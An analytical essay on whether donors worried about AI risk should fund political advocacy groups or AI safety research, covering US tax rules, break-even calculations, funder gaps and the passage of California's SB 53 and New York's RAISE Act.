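# Political AI advocacy or AI safety research: which should a donor fund?

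## What each kind of gift may pay for, and what it costs the donor

AI safety research is the technical study of how to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. Political AI advocacy is the effort to persuade lawmakers, officials or voters to support rules for the companies that build those systems. Donors who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe can fund either, and since 2024 some of them have argued in public about which does more good.

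In the United States, tax law affects the choice. Most nonprofit safety research is done by charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors get a deduction, and in exchange the charities may lobby only within limits and must stay out of elections. The more openly political work is done by 501(c)(4) groups, also called social welfare organisations. These may lobby without limit and do some election work, but their donors get no deduction. A donor therefore has to decide whether the extra political freedom is worth losing the deduction.

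Most of this debate has taken place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to compare gifts by how much good each dollar does. In November 2024, Michael Dickens wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that he preferred policy work to research because he thought researchers were too likely to fail to align AI with human aims before superintelligent AI arrived. A month later Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published a list of AI safety funding opportunities. In 2025 Tristan Williams wrote about the closure of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, and urged donors to give more to advocacy. His post prompted a forum user, Eevee, to ask on 1 October which groups could make best use of the next dollar. In that post, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025), Eevee assumed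 that individuals should generally prefer 501(c)(4) groups to charities. Dickens still preferred policy work in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), calling policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research.

*Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) makes the bluntest case for funding advocacy. An asterisk in the title leads to a second line: "if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead". Sophie Kim, a Stanford student on a gap year who was about to start at MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, wrote it in spring 2026 as a follow-up to Kim's essay on the expected stock-market listing of the AI company Anthropic. The advice is milder than the title. Kim suggests that donors work out what a planned gift to a charity would cost them after tax, and consider giving that smaller sum to a 501(c)(4) group. Comparing gifts at equal personal cost is the right approach, since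 donors have to live on what is left after tax whichever group gets the money.

### What the law allows

A donor who wants to influence AI policy can give to five kinds of recipient. The limits below are the federal ones for 2026.

| Recipient | Deductible? | Lobbying | Election work | Limit on one person's gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | Limited | Forbidden | None |
| 501(c)(4) group | No | Unlimited | Some, if it is not the main activity | None |
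| PAC | No | Not its purpose | Yes, including limited gifts to candidates | $5,000 a year |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | None |
| Candidate's campaign | No | Not its purpose | Its whole purpose | $3,500 per election |

"Lobbying" has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. It covers attempts to influence specific legislation, either by approaching lawmakers or by urging the public to contact them. lincolnq (2025) explains in *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think* that charitable money can pay for work outside this definition, including research, policy positions that are not about a particular bill, and efforts to persuade an agency to change its regulations. For example, an analyst at a charity may publish a paper arguing that AI companies should submit their models to outside testing, then take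 it to the agency that would write the rule. If the analyst asks a senator to vote for a testing bill, that time counts as lobbying.

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and Congress never put a number on "substantial". Most charities can instead file a short form to choose the fixed limits in section 501(h) of the tax code. A charity that does so may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. At most a quarter of this allowance may go on appeals to the public. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on asking people to call their representatives. If it exceeds its limits, it owes a 25% tax on the excess,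 and it can lose its exemption if it exceeds them by more than half over a four-year period.

These allowances are larger than the forum debate suggests. To show how little the safety side spends on lobbying, Kim cites the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group that spent $310,000 on it in 2025. An ordinary charity with a budget of $3.2 million could spend the same amount under the 501(h) schedule. However, the schedule's $1 million ceiling keeps any charity that uses it well below OpenAI, which by Kim's figures spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying that year, and the chipmaker Nvidia, which spent $4.95 million. A very large charity that stayed under the default test would face no fixed ceiling, but it would have to judge for itself how much lobbying was "substantial".

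Charities have no allowance for supporting or opposing candidates, and one that does so risks its tax exemption. A 501(c)(4) group may support or oppose candidates as long as social welfare remains its primary purpose. The tax authorities have never set a percentage for "primary", and lawyers commonly advise groups to keep election spending below half. The group cannot give directly to a federal candidate, but it can give to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group on the safety side, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. A donor who gives to such a group to fund lobbying may in practice be paying for campaign advertising, and should ask about this before giving.

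A campaign gets more advertising for each dollar than a super PAC does. In the weeks before an election, broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rate, while outside groups pay the market price, which lincolnq puts at two to three times as much at peak times. But gifts to campaigns also have the lowest cap. One person can give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and anything beyond that $7,000 has to go through a less efficient channel. Under federal law, only US citizens and permanent residents may give to campaigns or to either kind of PAC, so a donor on a work visa can give only to the two kinds of nonprofit.

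Large causes usually have both a charity and a 501(c)(4) group. In lincolnq's rough breakdown, the 501(c)(4) accounts for about 80% of the combined budget at the National Rifle Association, 40% at the American Civil Liberties Union and 15% at Planned Parenthood. AI safety organisations have begun to use the same structure. The Center for AI Safety is a charity, and the Action Fund is its 501(c)(4) counterpart. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy in Washington, has received large grants for both its charity and its 501(c)(4). A donor who has chosen an organisation may therefore still have to choose which of its two entities to fund.

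### Is the tax category the right line to draw?

Dickens objected, in a reply to Kim's post, that the distinction that matters is between research and advocacy, which does not match the tax categories. Donors should deal with this objection before working out the tax. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade, PauseAI and, on a loose definition, Lightcone Infrastructure are all charities that do advocacy. Lobbying is only one part of advocacy, and Dickens was unsure whether it was worth more than the parts a charity can do freely.

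Kim agreed that the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more, but defended the tax category as a shorthand for who else will pay. Charities that advocate can receive money from private foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already promised to charity) and employers' matching schemes, while lobbying groups mostly cannot. If the gap in funding is widest between these two categories, an individual's dollar goes furthest when given to a lobbying group. Dickens was not persuaded, because nearly all the advocacy charities on the list were short of money too. Most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk whatever its legal form, so lobbying groups' restricted access to funding did not obviously explain which groups were short.

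Dickens has the stronger logic in this exchange. A donor who thinks advocacy beats research can move a gift from a research charity to an advocacy charity and keep the whole deduction. The donor has to give up the deduction only to fund what a charity cannot do, which is lobbying beyond the 501(h) allowance and any work on elections. So the case for a 501(c)(4) group has to rest on the value of those activities, or on Kim's claim that nobody else will fund them. General arguments that laws matter more than laboratory results support giving to an advocacy charity just as much as giving to a 501(c)(4) group.

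### The break-even multiple

From 2026, two changes in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act reduce what a donor loses by giving up the deduction. Donors who itemise (list their deductions on the tax return) can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. And for people in the top bracket, who pay 37% on their last dollar of income, each deducted dollar saves at most 35 cents in tax.

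Let X be the gift the donor had planned to make to a charity, A the donor's adjusted gross income, and t the rate of tax relief. As long as X is bigger than the floor of 0.005A, the gift's real cost is

C = X − t(X − 0.005A).

C is also the amount the donor could give to a 501(c)(4) group instead and be no worse off. The break-even multiple, M = X / C, is how many times as much good per dollar the 501(c)(4) gift must do to match the charitable one.

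Kim works an example with an income of $5 million and a planned gift of $1 million. The floor is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 deductible. At 35% that saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The multiple, M, is 1,000,000 / 658,750, or about 1.52. This is close to the highest multiple that federal income tax can produce for a cash gift, because M approaches 1 / (1 − 0.35), or 1.54, as the floor shrinks relative to the gift. A user in the October 2025 thread guessed that anyone who preferred 501(c)(4) groups must think them more than 50% more effective, which is about right for a donor in the top bracket. At the 25% rate that lincolnq assumes, with no floor, M is 1.33.

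In Kim's second example, at the other extreme, an engineer with an income of $3 million gives $15,000 to AI safety. The floor is also $15,000, so none of the gift is deductible and the multiple is exactly 1. Even a slight advantage would then make the 501(c)(4) group the better choice.

The floor applies to everything a person gives to charity in the year, not to each gift. If the engineer also gives $50,000 to a university or a food bank, those gifts use up the floor, and all of the $15,000 for AI safety is deductible. Its real cost drops to $9,750 and the multiple rises to 1.54. Similarly, if the donor in the first example moves only $100,000 of the planned $1 million, the remaining $900,000 still covers the floor, so the part that moves loses the full 35% tax saving. The engineer's multiple of 1 therefore does not apply to most people who give seriously.

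State income tax relief can raise the multiple. If it added ten percentage points on the same deductible amount, the million-dollar gift would cost the donor $561,250 and the multiple would be 1.78.

Employer matching matters more than any of this. When a company matches an employee's gift dollar for dollar, the charity gets 2X while the donor still pays C, so the multiple doubles. The donor with the $5 million income would then need a 501(c)(4) group to do about 3.04 times as much good per dollar as the charity, and the engineer whose gift falls under the floor would need it to do twice as much. Matching schemes rarely cover 501(c)(4) groups, so giving to one instead usually forfeits the match. But the doubling applies only to gifts that would be matched, and most schemes have a yearly cap. An employee who has already reached the cap gives up no match by sending the next gift to one of these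 groups. It therefore makes sense for someone with a generous employer to use up the match on charities, including advocacy charities, before considering a 501(c)(4) group.

### Small donors, shares and gift tax

Most Americans, including some with six-figure incomes, do not itemise, as Eevee noted in the 2025 thread. They take the standard deduction, a flat amount that in 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing together. Until recently, giving to charity saved them no tax. From 2026 they can deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a couple. A single donor in the 24% bracket who gives $10,000 and does not itemise saves $240, which puts the multiple at 1.02.

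Even a fairly large gift may not change this much. A single person with an income of $150,000, a 24% tax rate and no other deductions who gives $20,000 can deduct $19,250 after the $750 floor. That is only $3,150 more than the standard deduction, which this person could have taken without giving, so the gift saves $756 in tax and the multiple is 1.04. A donor with an income of $200,000 whose mortgage interest and state taxes already exceed the standard deduction would save $4,560 on the same gift at the same tax rate, and the multiple would be 1.30. For the typical small donor, though, taxes are almost no reason to avoid 501(c)(4) groups.

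Kim warns that the simple formula does not cover shares that have risen in value. These shares matter because much of the expected new money would come from employees of AI companies, who hold stock that cost them little. A donor who gives a charity publicly traded shares held for more than a year can deduct their full market value and never pays tax on the gain. A donor who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) gets no deduction but also avoids capital gains tax, because a gift is not a sale. The 501(c)(4) can then sell the shares tax-free if it stays out of elections. If it spends on elections, it may owe tax on its investment income, including gains.

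Suppose the $1 million gift in the first example consists of shares with almost no purchase cost, which the donor would otherwise have sold. A sale would have left $762,000 after the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains. The deduction is worth $341,250 as before, so giving the shares to a charity costs the donor $420,750. At the same cost, the donor could sell shares and give a 501(c)(4) group $420,750 in cash, which makes the multiple 2.38, or give it about $552,000 in shares directly, which makes the multiple 1.81. Anyone with a large unrealised gain who wants to fund a 501(c)(4) group should therefore give it shares rather than cash, provided the group can take them.

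By contrast, a donor who gives appreciated property to a political organisation, such as a campaign or PAC, owes tax as if they had sold it, under section 84 of the tax code. The rules on political giving are easy to get wrong. Transformer corrected an article on the subject twice after a reader pointed out that gifts to campaigns are not deductible and do not avoid capital gains tax, and that gifts to political 501(c)(4) groups are not deductible either.

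Congress exempted gifts to 501(c)(4) groups from gift tax in 2015, and gifts to political organisations were already exempt. The tax can still matter when a donor gives money directly to a person, such as an independent researcher or a campaigner with no organisation. Such a gift is not deductible, and anything above $19,000 to one person in 2026 counts against the donor's lifetime allowance.

A donor who commits money too early can lose the choice between advocacy and research. Donors often move shares into a donor-advised fund shortly before selling the rest, so that they can take the whole deduction that year and choose the recipients later. lincolnq used to consider a dollar in such a fund about as good as a dollar in the bank, but changed that view after looking into politics. Money in the fund can go to charities but not to a campaign or a PAC, and usually not to a 501(c)(4) group.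 A donor who expects a windfall and thinks lobbying or elections might be the best use of it has to set some of the money aside before putting the rest in a fund and claiming the deduction.

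## Who else would pay for the work

A top-bracket donor who gives cash to a 501(c)(4) group needs the group to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar as a charity. The usual reason to expect this is that large funders will not pay for the group's work, so an individual's gift fills a gap instead of replacing money that would have come anyway. There was good evidence of such a gap in 2024 and 2025. By late 2026 the best-funded advocacy group on the safety side had raised more than $100 million, and the case for giving depended much more on which group would get the money.

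### Legal barriers

The law makes it awkward for many institutions to fund 501(c)(4) groups but seldom forbids it. A private foundation, which usually holds one family's or company's money, may fund such a group's non-partisan work. Kim explains in a footnote that the foundation must then exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means checking the group beforehand and collecting reports on how it spends the money. The foundation also owes a penalty tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying. Most foundations avoid this by giving only to charities. Tristan Williams, who worked at the Center for AI Policy until it closed, estimated that the restrictions on foundations, donor-advised funds and matching schemes make about 38% of American giving unavailable to 501(c)(4) groups.

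The tax code does not explain why the field's largest funder would leave an AI advocacy group unfunded. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly directs the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz also sit on the board of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) group that spent $58.6 million across all its causes in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. AI Analytics' *OPEN PHILANTHROPY POLICY FUND* lists an official ruling date of January 2026 for a second 501(c)(4), the Open Philanthropy Policy Fund.

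### What Open Philanthropy chose to fund

Open Philanthropy has funded political advocacy on AI, though some accounts of the gap leave the impression that it stayed out altogether. In August 2024 it recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Open Philanthropy calls an advocacy organisation on its grant page. It also recommended $3 million over two years for ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation.

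The ARI money came through the Action Fund. Kindora, a site that compiles grants from tax filings, lists it at $2.95 million. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* (2026) counts $16.8 million in grants for 2024, so the ARI money was about a sixth of the total. Kindora also lists earlier grants of $341,660 for "AI policy" to IFP Action, the political arm of a Washington think tank, and $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for policy work on AI. All these sums are small compared with the funder's grants to charities. According to Kim, Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million in 2025 to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and nearly $40 million to the MATS fellowship.

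The Action Fund's lobbying reports probably have nothing to do with AI. For the second quarter of 2026 it filed two reports of $110,000 each with the Washington firm Kyle House Group, and neither lists an issue. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, connected them with AI only by pointing to the funder's general interest in the subject. Kyle House Group (2025) reported the same sum from the same client for the first quarter of 2025 and described the work as advocacy on American foreign aid. The older bills in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund* are also foreign aid bills.

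Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance grants, wrote on the EA Forum (as lukeprog) that the boundary was fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended conservative groups to other donors. He thought millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work, but that years of searching had turned up only a few groups good enough to receive it. A critic replied that referrals were a poor substitute, because Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, particularly for his own team, though he had acknowledged that the other donors declined most of the team's recommendations. Good Ventures later agreed to consider a wider range of conservative AI policy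 work, case by case.

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd estimated what such exclusions were worth to other donors, based on his recent work recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder in the field. Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so organisations it would not support could reach only about a quarter of the total. Todd estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that grant round. If so, a dollar given to the best of them did 1.5 to 3 times as much good as a dollar given where Good Ventures was active, at least in the grantmakers' own judgement.

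Most of that range is above the break-even multiple for cash gifts. But most of the organisations Todd had in mind were charities, such as Republican-leaning think tanks and the group behind the LessWrong website. A donor could take advantage of the gap by giving to them and still claim the deduction. The clearest 501(c)(4) example on Todd's list was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which could have used more money. It got nothing from Open Philanthropy and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

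### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been the most willing of the large funders to pay for political work. In the round Todd described, it planned to give $5 million to $15 million, gave over $19 million, and still didn't fully fund some good applications. Williams went through funders' published grants in 2025 and found that the fund had also supported the Center for AI Policy and Encode, a group that works on state and federal legislation. The Future of Life Institute, which has a 501(c)(4) arm, had recently given to Encode as well.

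Other funders kept away from 501(c)(4) groups. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, left them out of both its AI recommendations and its catastrophic-risk fund's grants. Williams found no sign that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, had ever supported one. Longview Philanthropy listed no such grants either, but it does not publish most of its grants. A new lobbying group in 2025 therefore had about three institutions to approach, including Open Philanthropy.

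### Estimates of the gap

Williams also estimated how much money went to direct advocacy, the kind of work that 501(c)(4) groups do. Based on published grants, the share was below 2% of all AI safety funding. Funders often keep political grants quiet, and the published lists leave out individual donors, so Williams widened this to a 90% range of 1% to 15%. The best guess of 2.5% came from an unnamed contact who knew the funders, and amounts to $20 million of a total of about $800 million a year. That total was also a guess, somewhere between $400 million and $2 billion, so the extremes of the two ranges allow anything from $4 million to $300 million. The estimate is good enough to show that direct advocacy got a small share of the money, but not how neglected advocacy as a whole was, because it leaves out advocacy by charities.

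Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, used LinkedIn data to estimate that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate, according to Dickens's survey of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities. Williams thought five to one was more realistic. LinkedIn profiles are a crude guide because the same job can count as research or advocacy. Williams wrote reports at the Center that colleagues handed to congressional staff, and counts them as advocacy. The summary of Dickens's survey puts spending on turning safety ideas into law at less than 10% of spending on research, but Dickens says in the body that he made no serious attempt to measure the split.

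All three of these writers want more advocacy, and none of their figures is precise. But Open Philanthropy's own grant records show the same imbalance.

Kim's contrast between $310,000 and more than $100 million is more striking but less useful to a donor. It compares lobbying by one group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, with lobbying by 11 technology companies, and companies of that size also lobby about taxes, competition and much else. OpenAI alone outspent the Action Fund by about ten to one, compared with about three hundred to one for all 11 companies. Kim calls the Action Fund the biggest AI safety group of its kind, but Williams thought ARI had the largest team, so the Action Fund may not have been the safety side's main lobbying operation. The industry would still be far ahead if every safety group's spending were counted, but a donor can't learn from that gap whether good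 work is going unfunded.

Kim also wrote that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed for 2025 appeared to be for policy work. A commenter said this was too low and named five more among the grants above $1 million alone, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security and Global Shield, which does advocacy on catastrophic risks. Kim admitted to searching the list for the word "policy", but answered that the extra recipients all seemed to be charities. The correction refutes the idea that Coefficient Giving neglected policy, but not Kim's narrower claim that it rarely funded 501(c)(4) groups.

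### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy is the main example used to support the view that funders' standards for advocacy are too high. It asked Congress for a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers, and for smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. In about two years, its staff held over 406 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 people. It endorsed about a dozen bills. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft legislation, which included widening the powers of a safety office and protecting the financial independence of safety officials. It ran out of money and closed in 2025. Williams conceded afterwards that nobody really knew how much difference it had made.

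The Center's managers made serious mistakes. They hired too quickly, ended up with people who did not suit their jobs, and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about the Center's direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Williams began writing about the closure believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed position after several people who knew the funders said the main problem was the Center itself. As far as Williams knew, every funder had evaluated it at least briefly. Williams still thought funders set the bar too high, partly because they feared that advocacy could backfire.

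Green-Lowe blamed the way funders make decisions. Their grantmaking teams, by his count, had about four people with research backgrounds for every one with advocacy experience, and they used no written scoring criteria. He had earlier run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn. Nobody told the Center how many meetings, accepted edits or press mentions would justify its budget. If donors had done so in 2023, he wrote, he might have turned down the job or changed the group's work to meet the targets.

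The Center's own failings are enough to explain why a careful funder would have said no. The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed it for a time, and other advocacy groups kept their funding, so the closure is weak evidence of a general refusal to pay for advocacy. Green-Lowe's complaint about procedure has merit, but by his own account grantmakers used the same informal methods for research grants, so vague criteria alone cannot explain why advocacy lost out. Grantmakers' lack of advocacy experience is a better explanation, though nobody has shown that it changed a particular decision. Few institutions were willing to consider a 501(c)(4) group, so one that lost their confidence had almost nowhere else to apply. A handful of individual donors could have given the Center a second chance if they believed that its later restructuring had solved the problems.

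### The gap in late 2026

Most of this evidence predates a large change in the field's finances. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group with allied super PACs. That gift matched Williams's estimate for all direct advocacy in a year. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had ruled out spending the money on advertising in federal elections, contrary to what news outlets had assumed. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

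Other donors have given Public First Action more than Anthropic has. The group announced on 30 June that it had raised over $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first gift, so about $60 million came from other donors (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, notes that those donors' identities are not public. Anthropic's July gift takes the total past $100 million.

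Even with Anthropic's restriction, its money raises the amount that Public First Action can legally spend on elections. The usual ceiling on a 501(c)(4) group's election spending is half of its total, so each Anthropic dollar spent on public education leaves room for almost another dollar of election spending from other donors.

Safety-side election committees were nonetheless short of money over the summer. They had spent nearly $28 million by late June, against $22 million on the industry's side, according to Transformer figures reported by Fortune (2026), but they had little in reserve. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that Public First PAC ended June with about $494,000, while Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, held $31.5 million. Anthropic's executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised that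 quarter. The company's chief executive gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The midterms are now over, and anyone giving for the 2028 elections has to guess how much of the shortfall others will have covered by then.

Other donors may pay for much of the political advocacy. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich as their employers go public, and some of them to spend heavily on politics. But Leicht doubts that the field can absorb the money. Only a few groups in Washington have experienced political leadership, a reputable super PAC and working relationships in Congress. A new group needs time to recruit senior people whom others in Washington already trust, test its messages and build a record. Leicht also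 thinks more money for the established groups soon buys less, because once a group has won over a presidential candidate and a few lawmakers, additional spending goes mainly into expensive election fights.

Leicht acknowledges a stake in this argument, having liked a federal AI bill that ARI campaigned against. But the point about capacity does not depend on the bill's merits, and it fits Muehlhauser's experience of having too few good conservative groups for the money available. A reply to Kim's post suggests that the shortage is partly a lack of employers. The commenter, based in Britain with five or six years' experience in advocacy and lobbying, had looked for six to twelve months and seen only one or two suitable jobs in AI safety. Leicht wants institutional funders to start new groups now, with a wider range of politics, and wants future donors to announce early what they would support.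 A donor who accepts this should prefer to help a promising new organisation hire its first senior staff rather than add to the largest group's budget.

For smaller groups the picture is less clear, and much of the public information is a year old or more.

| Group | Work | Last known funding position |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Broad AI policy in Washington | Two-year grant of $3 million from August 2024; Kim could not tell whether support had continued |
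| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Chip security and export controls | Seeking money in 2025 |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbying Congress on the risks of superintelligent AI | Funded for most of 2026, as of October 2025 |
| Secure AI Project | State AI safety bills | In 2025, seeking money for 2026 and 2027, with gifts of any size welcome |
| Encode | State and federal legislation | Grants from two large funders by 2025, but still seeking more |
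| ControlAI | Briefing lawmakers on extinction risk | Accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more in spring 2026 |
| PauseAI US (a charity) | Local campaigning for a treaty to halt advanced AI | Seeking money in 2025 |

Todd guessed in December 2024 that other donors would cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. That has happened for Public First Action's policy work. It may not have happened for a group like the Secure AI Project, which told donors that many small gifts would show broad support, which a single large grant cannot do.

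Whether a donor should fill a group's funding gap depends on why the gap exists. Muehlhauser, by then writing for Coefficient Giving, listed several reasons it might not fully fund an organisation it considers good. The group may want a wider mix of funders, and other money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at its application. In these cases an individual's gift can do a lot of good. But Coefficient Giving may also have examined the extra work and judged that it would do too little good per dollar. The donor would then be disagreeing with people who have probably seen more of the group's work, and would need a specific reason to think them wrong.

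## Estimating what a dollar buys

A donor who thinks the large funders have underrated a group needs to estimate what one more dollar to that group would achieve. To compare lobbying with safety research, the donor can estimate what each costs per basis point of risk reduction, which is a drop of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of an existential catastrophe such as human extinction.

A gift to advocacy reduces the risk from AI only if the campaign raises the chance that a law passes and the law reduces the risk. A gift to research does so only if researchers find a method that works, AI developers adopt it, and its use reduces the risk. The expected benefit of either gift is the product of the estimates for each step, so a low estimate for any step lowers the benefit per dollar. The table applies this calculation to four ways of spending $2 million. All the inputs are invented.

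| What the $2 million pays for | Calculation | Basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign that adds 5 points to the chance of a law worth 2 basis points | 5% × 2 | 0.1 | $20 million |
| A campaign that adds 25 points to the chance of the same law | 25% × 2 | 0.5 | $4 million |
| Research with a 10% chance of producing a method worth 2 basis points, which developers are 50% likely to adopt | 10% × 50% × 2 | 0.1 | $20 million |
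| The same research, where a law makes adoption certain | 10% × 100% × 2 | 0.2 | $10 million |

The two campaigns differ only in how much they raise the law's chances, and nobody can observe that increase. A bill passes or fails once, and people who followed it closely can disagree about whether the campaign added 5 points or 25. The price differs fivefold between those two estimates, far more than tax changes it. A top-bracket donor giving cash has a break-even multiple of about 1.52, so the campaign would have to add 7.6 points instead of 5 to match research at $20 million per basis point.

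The figures are also averages over the whole $2 million. A marginal dollar may buy much less if the campaign already has the staff it needs, or much more if it is one lobbyist short.

### Why donors choose different inputs

Kim argues for advocacy mainly because it can get safety techniques adopted. One company may use a new technique voluntarily, but its competitors probably won't if it slows them down or reduces their profits. A law can require them to use it. Kim adds that rules on testing, disclosure and liability slow the race between companies, which gives researchers more time.

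If superintelligent AI is a few years away, donors have more reason to fund work that produces results soon, and a research programme that needs a decade is worth little. This is partly why Dickens prefers policy work. But legislation can be slow too. California's legislature took up its first major bill on advanced AI in 2024, the governor vetoed it, and a weaker successor took effect only in January 2026.

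The main argument for research is that lawmakers need it to know what to require. They can order companies to test their models for dangerous behaviour, but the order does little good if the tests miss it. Research matters less for some laws, such as a pause in AI development or protection for whistleblowers, which don't depend on a good test for deception. A commenter on Kim's post thought the most effective policies, such as a pause and international cooperation, were already known but neglected because people assumed politics was hopeless. A donor who expects governments to adopt only technical standards should therefore value research more than one who thinks a pause is achievable.

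### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 is the best available test of what 501(c)(4) groups can achieve. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. The official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that formally back a bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

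The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report them.

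Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, notes that SB 53 was already a reduced version of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, and lacked several of its testing and safety requirements.

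SB 53 only partly supports Kim's point about adoption. It makes a company's own safety plan legally binding but, according to the committee's analysis, sets no specific standard for what the plan must contain. A developer can leave a promising technique out of its plan without breaking the law. The first official evidence on how well the law works should come in 2027, since the state must publish annual summaries of reported incidents starting that January.

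The same law is also a recent example of research put into practice. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate advanced models. The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53, which was written to implement its recommendations, became law three months later. This was policy research requested by a governor who could act on it, so it is weak evidence about whether a company would adopt a technical method developed by a charity. But it shows that research and advocacy can contribute to the same result, so a donor who credits the whole law to either one will overestimate what it achieved.

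Dividing the credit among the advocates is no easier. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits Wiener and the three sponsors, after what it calls a multi-year campaign. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Encode as one of the main drivers of a coalition of more than 20 groups that wrote to the governor. Anthropic supported the bill, Meta called it a positive step, and an earlier version passed the state senate 37–0. If the bill needed all three sponsors, each can claim the whole law, and donors who add up the claims will count it three times. If any two would have been enough, no single sponsor changed the outcome. The Center for AI Policy counted meetings and accepted edits, which are even weaker evidence than a law that risk has fallen.

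New York's RAISE Act shows how much of its value a bill can lose after it passes. Both chambers approved it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its entire text with a near copy of SB 53, City & State (2025) reported. The original bill banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law has no such ban and requires no annual independent audit, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier round of changes had already removed the audit. Fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*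 (2025).

Legislators won some things back. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks who said Hochul's proposal left out the duty to report security incidents. The version she signed on 19 December requires incident reports, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). New York also went beyond California by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements with the state and help pay for the office that regulates them, and by letting that office write further reporting rules.

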